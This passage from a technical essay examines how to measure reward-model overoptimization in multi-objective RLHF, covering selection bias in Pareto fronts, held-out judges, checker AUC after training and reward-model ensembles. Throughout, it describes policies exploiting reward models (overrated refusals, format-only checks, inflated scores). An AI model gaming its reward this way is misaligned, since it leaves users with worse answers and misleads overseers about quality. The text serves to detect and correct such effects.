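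They scored the results with a larger reward model fitted to the same comparisons. Because it might make the same errors as the reward models used in training, they also had PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not seen the comparisons, judge the responses. PaLM 2 judged each pair eight times in each order, so that a response's position could not decide the winner.

The two-reward example with peaks shows what a sweep can reveal. These are the hypervolumes of its three-policy front from (−1, −1), if the held-out scorer measures the gold reward exactly:

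| KL divergence (nats) | Apparent hypervolume | Gold hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 2.9 |
| 4.5 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 15 | 0 |

A laboratory that trained only at 4.5 nats would publish a larger hypervolume than one that stopped at 2 nats, though its real value would be about a third as large. If only one optimization strength is measured, the gap between the two columns shows that the reward models overrate the policies, but not whether less training would have been better.

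### Calibrating with human ratings

The rated responses have to come from the optimized policies. In the example, each reward model's errors average zero over the starting model's responses, so ratings of those responses would show no overstatement.

Suppose people rate 100 responses from the policy trained only for harmlessness, on the same scale as the reward. The average of reward minus rating estimates the overstatement, which is 1.41 in this example at 2 nats. The reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 1. If individual ratings are equally noisy, each difference has a standard deviation of 1.41, and the average of 100 has a standard error of 0.14. The laboratory can subtract the estimate from the policy's average reward over all 1,000 prompts.

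This takes far fewer judgments than ranking two close competitors, because the ratings only have to show how wrong the reward model is. Overstatements below about 0.4 would often go undetected. A correction estimated on one policy doesn't carry over to others, because the overstatement varies with the preference weights and the optimization strength.

### Choosing points after seeing their scores

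Choosing the best of several noisy measurements, as Zhou's team did for their win-rate fronts, inflates a front even when the scorer is perfect. Suppose 11 policies are equally good and each average score has a standard error of 0.05. The expected maximum of 11 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.59, so the policy that looks best will on average look about 0.05 × 1.59 = 0.08 better than it is. This assumes the errors are independent. If all the policies answer the same prompts, they share part of the error, and that part does not affect which one looks best.

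The excess grows slowly with the number of candidates. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, study the related problem of picking the best of K responses by an imperfect score. For errors with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, they prove that the average excess is at most √(2v log K), where v bounds the variance of the errors. Here the bound is 0.11 for 11 candidates and 0.15 for 110, the number there would be with ten checkpoints for each weighting.

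Drawing a front selects policies after their scores are known, because it drops the dominated points. Suppose the 11 policies are identical, with a true score of (0, 0) and independent errors on the two axes. If they are ranked from highest to lowest on the first score, the policy in place k is undominated only if its second score is higher than those of all the policies ranked above it, which has a probability of 1/k. On average, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/11 = 3.0 policies remain, so the plot shows a short front with an apparent trade-off between policies that do not differ.

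The hypervolume is inflated too. With a reference point of (−1, −1), its true value is 1, but the highest score on each axis is about 0.08 too high, so the measured value averages about 1.16.

### Fronts that change on new data

*Mind the Gap* (Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem in ordinary machine learning, when tuning a model's settings for several goals at once. It pointed out that a model on the validation front can be dominated on test data. Dropping such models before computing the test hypervolume gives too high a value, because a user choosing from the validation front might have picked one. Dropping them also rewards a method for submitting as many models as possible and selecting among them on the test data.

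They propose choosing the models on the validation data, then computing two fronts from those models' test scores. The optimistic front keeps the models that no other model dominates. The pessimistic front keeps the models that dominate no other. For example, suppose A, B and C score (1, 4), (3, 3) and (2.5, 1) on the test data. B now dominates C, so the optimistic front is A and B, with a hypervolume of 10 measured from (0, 0). The pessimistic front is A and C, with a hypervolume of 5.5.

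Feurer's team tested the idea on a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, with precision and recall as the two goals. They tuned a random forest and a linear classifier by trying random settings:

| Hypervolume (higher is better) | Forest, 200 settings | Forest, 500 settings | Linear, 200 settings | Linear, 500 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 0.643 | 0.656 | 0.633 | 0.634 |
| Test, optimistic | 0.627 | 0.638 | 0.599 | 0.592 |
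| Test, pessimistic | 0.606 | 0.572 | 0.586 | 0.564 |

More search raised the forest's validation score and lowered its pessimistic test score. Feurer's team count one method as beating another only if its pessimistic hypervolume exceeds the other's optimistic hypervolume. By this rule, the forest wins at 200 settings but neither method wins at 500, although the forest leads by 0.02 on validation data. These results come from a single split of one small dataset, and the team leave repeated splits and measurement noise to future work.

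### Choosing on one sample and reporting on another

For language models, the equivalent is to choose weightings, checkpoints and training runs on one set of prompts and report the chosen policies' scores on another. This removes the bias from individual scores but not all of it from the hypervolume, which again takes the best score on each axis. In the example with 11 identical policies, the three or so selected on the first sample would have an average optimistic hypervolume of about 1.08 on the second, and a pessimistic one close to the true value of 1.

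Each reported score also needs a confidence interval. Two objectives and 11 policies give 22 scores, and at 95% confidence each, about one of the 22 intervals will miss its true value. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) proves that error bounds for separate objectives also hold jointly if the allowed error probability is split among them. Extending this argument to all 22 scores means calculating each interval at 99.8% confidence. This makes the intervals about 56% wider, and returning them to their original width takes 2.4 times as many prompts.

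Papers often publish fronts without measuring them on a second sample. In MOA, Liao and colleagues drew training fronts from the rewards of all the intermediate checkpoints. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also draws fronts from checkpoints, in this case of models trained to solve math problems accurately, briefly and clearly, and reports results from a test set. If the same test scores decided which checkpoints were on the front, the front overrepresents checkpoints that scored well by luck.

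Their tables then average the scores over each front. This average can fall when a front improves, for example when a policy with very brief but less accurate responses is added to it. Lu's team acknowledge that a better average does not guarantee a better front.

With REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, they found that some runs with identical settings converged much faster than others. They therefore trained every method, including the baselines, three times and reported the run that converged fastest. They disclose this and apply it equally, but picking the fastest run still favors methods whose results vary more. The best of three normal draws is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. If two methods have the same average accuracy, but standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04 between runs, the more variable method's best run will be about 0.017 higher on average.

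The estimated bias from selecting one of three runs is as large as the differences in the table from Lu's team. One of their methods beat the fixed-weight baseline by 0.016 and 0.012 in accuracy at two weightings and lost by 0.010 at the third. The actual bias may be smaller because they selected for speed, not accuracy. They could have reported the mean and spread of all three runs without further training.

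Testing on a new sample of problems corrects for luck but not for a model exploiting the reward. The clarity reward in these experiments is a rule that looks for explicit steps, marked by words such as "first" and "second", so a held-out scorer or a human reader would still have to judge whether the explanations are clearer.

### Testing a reward model on the trained policy's responses

A laboratory can also test the reward models themselves on the responses its policies now write. Eisenstein's team measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked a policy's responses during training. Agreement fell, most when the KL penalty was weak and when the two models did not share pretraining. A laboratory can calculate the same statistic for its training and held-out reward models without extra model runs.

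Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) show in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* that a reward model's score can also fall because the policy has improved, even if the reward model has not become worse. They consider tasks in which a response succeeds only if it meets two conditions, F and M, and a checker that scores only F. The test compares the checker's scores with overall success using the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Ties count half, so an AUC of 0.5 is chance.

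Let q be the share of failures that meet condition F and fail only on M. Now draw one success and one failure at random. With probability 1 − q the failure violates F, which is the kind of failure the checker should catch, and the success scores higher with probability A_own. With probability q the failure meets F, and the success scores higher with probability A_cross. Adding the two cases gives

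AUC = (1 − q) · A_own + q · A_cross

A perfect checker of F has an A_own of 1. It scores successes and failures that meet F equally, so its A_cross is 0.5 and its AUC is 1 − q/2. As the policy learns to meet F, q rises toward 1 and even a perfect checker's AUC falls toward chance.

Cieślak and Łubiński measured this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. A response succeeded only if its answer was correct and in a specified format, but the checker scored only the format.

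| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Responses in the right format | 42% | 98% |
| Share of failures in the right format, q | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| AUC on format failures, A_own | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| AUC on other failures, A_cross | 0.507 | 0.489 |
| AUC against overall success | 0.919 | 0.506 |

Before training, the formula gives 0.84 × 0.997 + 0.16 × 0.507 = 0.92. After training, it gives 0.04 × 0.995 + 0.96 × 0.489 = 0.51, even though the checker is still almost perfect at the task it was built for.

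After training, the overall AUC gives almost no information about the checker. Because A_cross must lie between 0 and 1, the values before training imply that A_own is at least 0.90, but the values after training are compatible with any A_own from 0 to 1.

The same thing can happen along a front. Suppose a laboratory labels a response acceptable only if it is both helpful and harmless, then tests its harmlessness model against that label at every weighting. Near the harmless end, most unacceptable responses are refusals, which are harmless. If q, the share of unacceptable responses that are harmless, rises from 0.2 to 0.9 along the front, a perfect harmlessness model's AUC drops from 0.90 to 0.55, and a reader could easily mistake the drop for overoptimization.

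Acting on the mistake can damage accurate checkers. In a test on software for analyzing heart recordings, Cieślak and Łubiński retrained such checkers on the improved policy's outputs, labeled by overall success. For one policy, AUC on the original component dropped from 1.00 to 0.88 for one type of checker and to 0.57 for the other. Labeling the component correctly did not fully prevent the damage, because the new outputs contained few of the failures the checkers were supposed to catch. Adding outputs from the original policy kept the AUC at 1.00. Earlier evidence shows that fresh comparisons improve reward models, but the new data must still include the old failures.

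Testing each component on its own failures fixes this. For a front, that means asking raters about each quality separately and testing the harmlessness model only on how well it separates harmful responses from good ones. Finding the harmful responses can take a lot of labeling. To collect 50 format failures, the researchers would need to label about 60 failed responses at q = 0.16 but 1,250 at q = 0.96.

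If a policy has almost stopped producing a kind of failure, a laboratory can add known failures from the starting model. These show whether the reward model still ranks the old failures correctly, but not whether the policy has found new responses that the model overrates. In one such case the researchers describe, a generator reached a predicted feasibility of 0.9999 when only 1.8% of its outputs were feasible. The AUC also measures only the order of scores, so it can't detect a reward model that overrates every response by the same amount. Humans still need to rate the optimized policy's highest-scoring responses.

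### Ensembles as a partial guard

An ensemble combines several reward models for the same objective, usually by averaging their scores. As with averaged parameters, this cancels only errors that differ between the models. Eisenstein's team pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fitted each one to the preference data five times to get 25 reward models for their ensembles. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. When one reward model picked the best of several responses, models that shared its pretraining seed rated its choice more highly than models with a different seed did.

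Ensembles of five reward models gave better policies than single reward models, and ensembles whose members differed in pretraining did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but neither kind eliminated overoptimization. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and those trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answers. All the models in each ensemble rewarded these tendencies. Even with an ensemble, summaries at the factuality end of a front between factuality and quality would therefore still be shorter than those at the quality end.

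Afrin and Shihab calculate how much averaging can help. If each of J reward models has an error variance of σ² and the errors have an average correlation of ρ, the error variance of the mean score is

σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

With ρ = 0.5, five models reduce the variance only to 0.6σ², and no number of models can bring it below 0.5σ². The table applies this to the policy trained for harmlessness alone in the two-reward example, at 2 nats:

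| Reward models averaged | Gold gain | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 1.58 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 1.63 | 0.82 |
| One without error | 2.00 | 0 |

The models share the remaining error, so their disagreement does not reveal it. If every model overrates polite refusals by one point, their scores are the same as if polite refusals were one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove in general that the ensemble's scores cannot distinguish these cases, so a laboratory needs some outside measure of quality.

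An outside measure has its own errors, which can make a reward model look worse than it is. If a reward model's error variance is 1, a held-out judge's is 0.5, and their errors are independent, the difference between their scores has a variance of 1.5. With two held-out judges whose errors are unrelated, the researcher can subtract each judge's score from the reward and take the covariance of the two differences. This removes the judges' errors and gives the correct value of 1. Afrin and Shihab recommend using two different kinds of measure, such as an exact check and a language model, since two similar language models may share errors.

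In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a panel of models evaluated the policy's answers to GSM8K problems. The reward was smoother than with a single evaluator, but with extended training it kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

Ensembles also add computation to training. With five reward models for each of two objectives, every response needs ten scores. WARM, by Ramé and colleagues, avoids this by averaging the parameters of the reward models into a single model. But averaging works only if the models share their pretraining, and according to Eisenstein's results, shared pretraining leaves them with more of the same errors. For the same reason, a laboratory that trains on an ensemble should choose a held-out scorer with different pretraining rather than a member of the ensemble.
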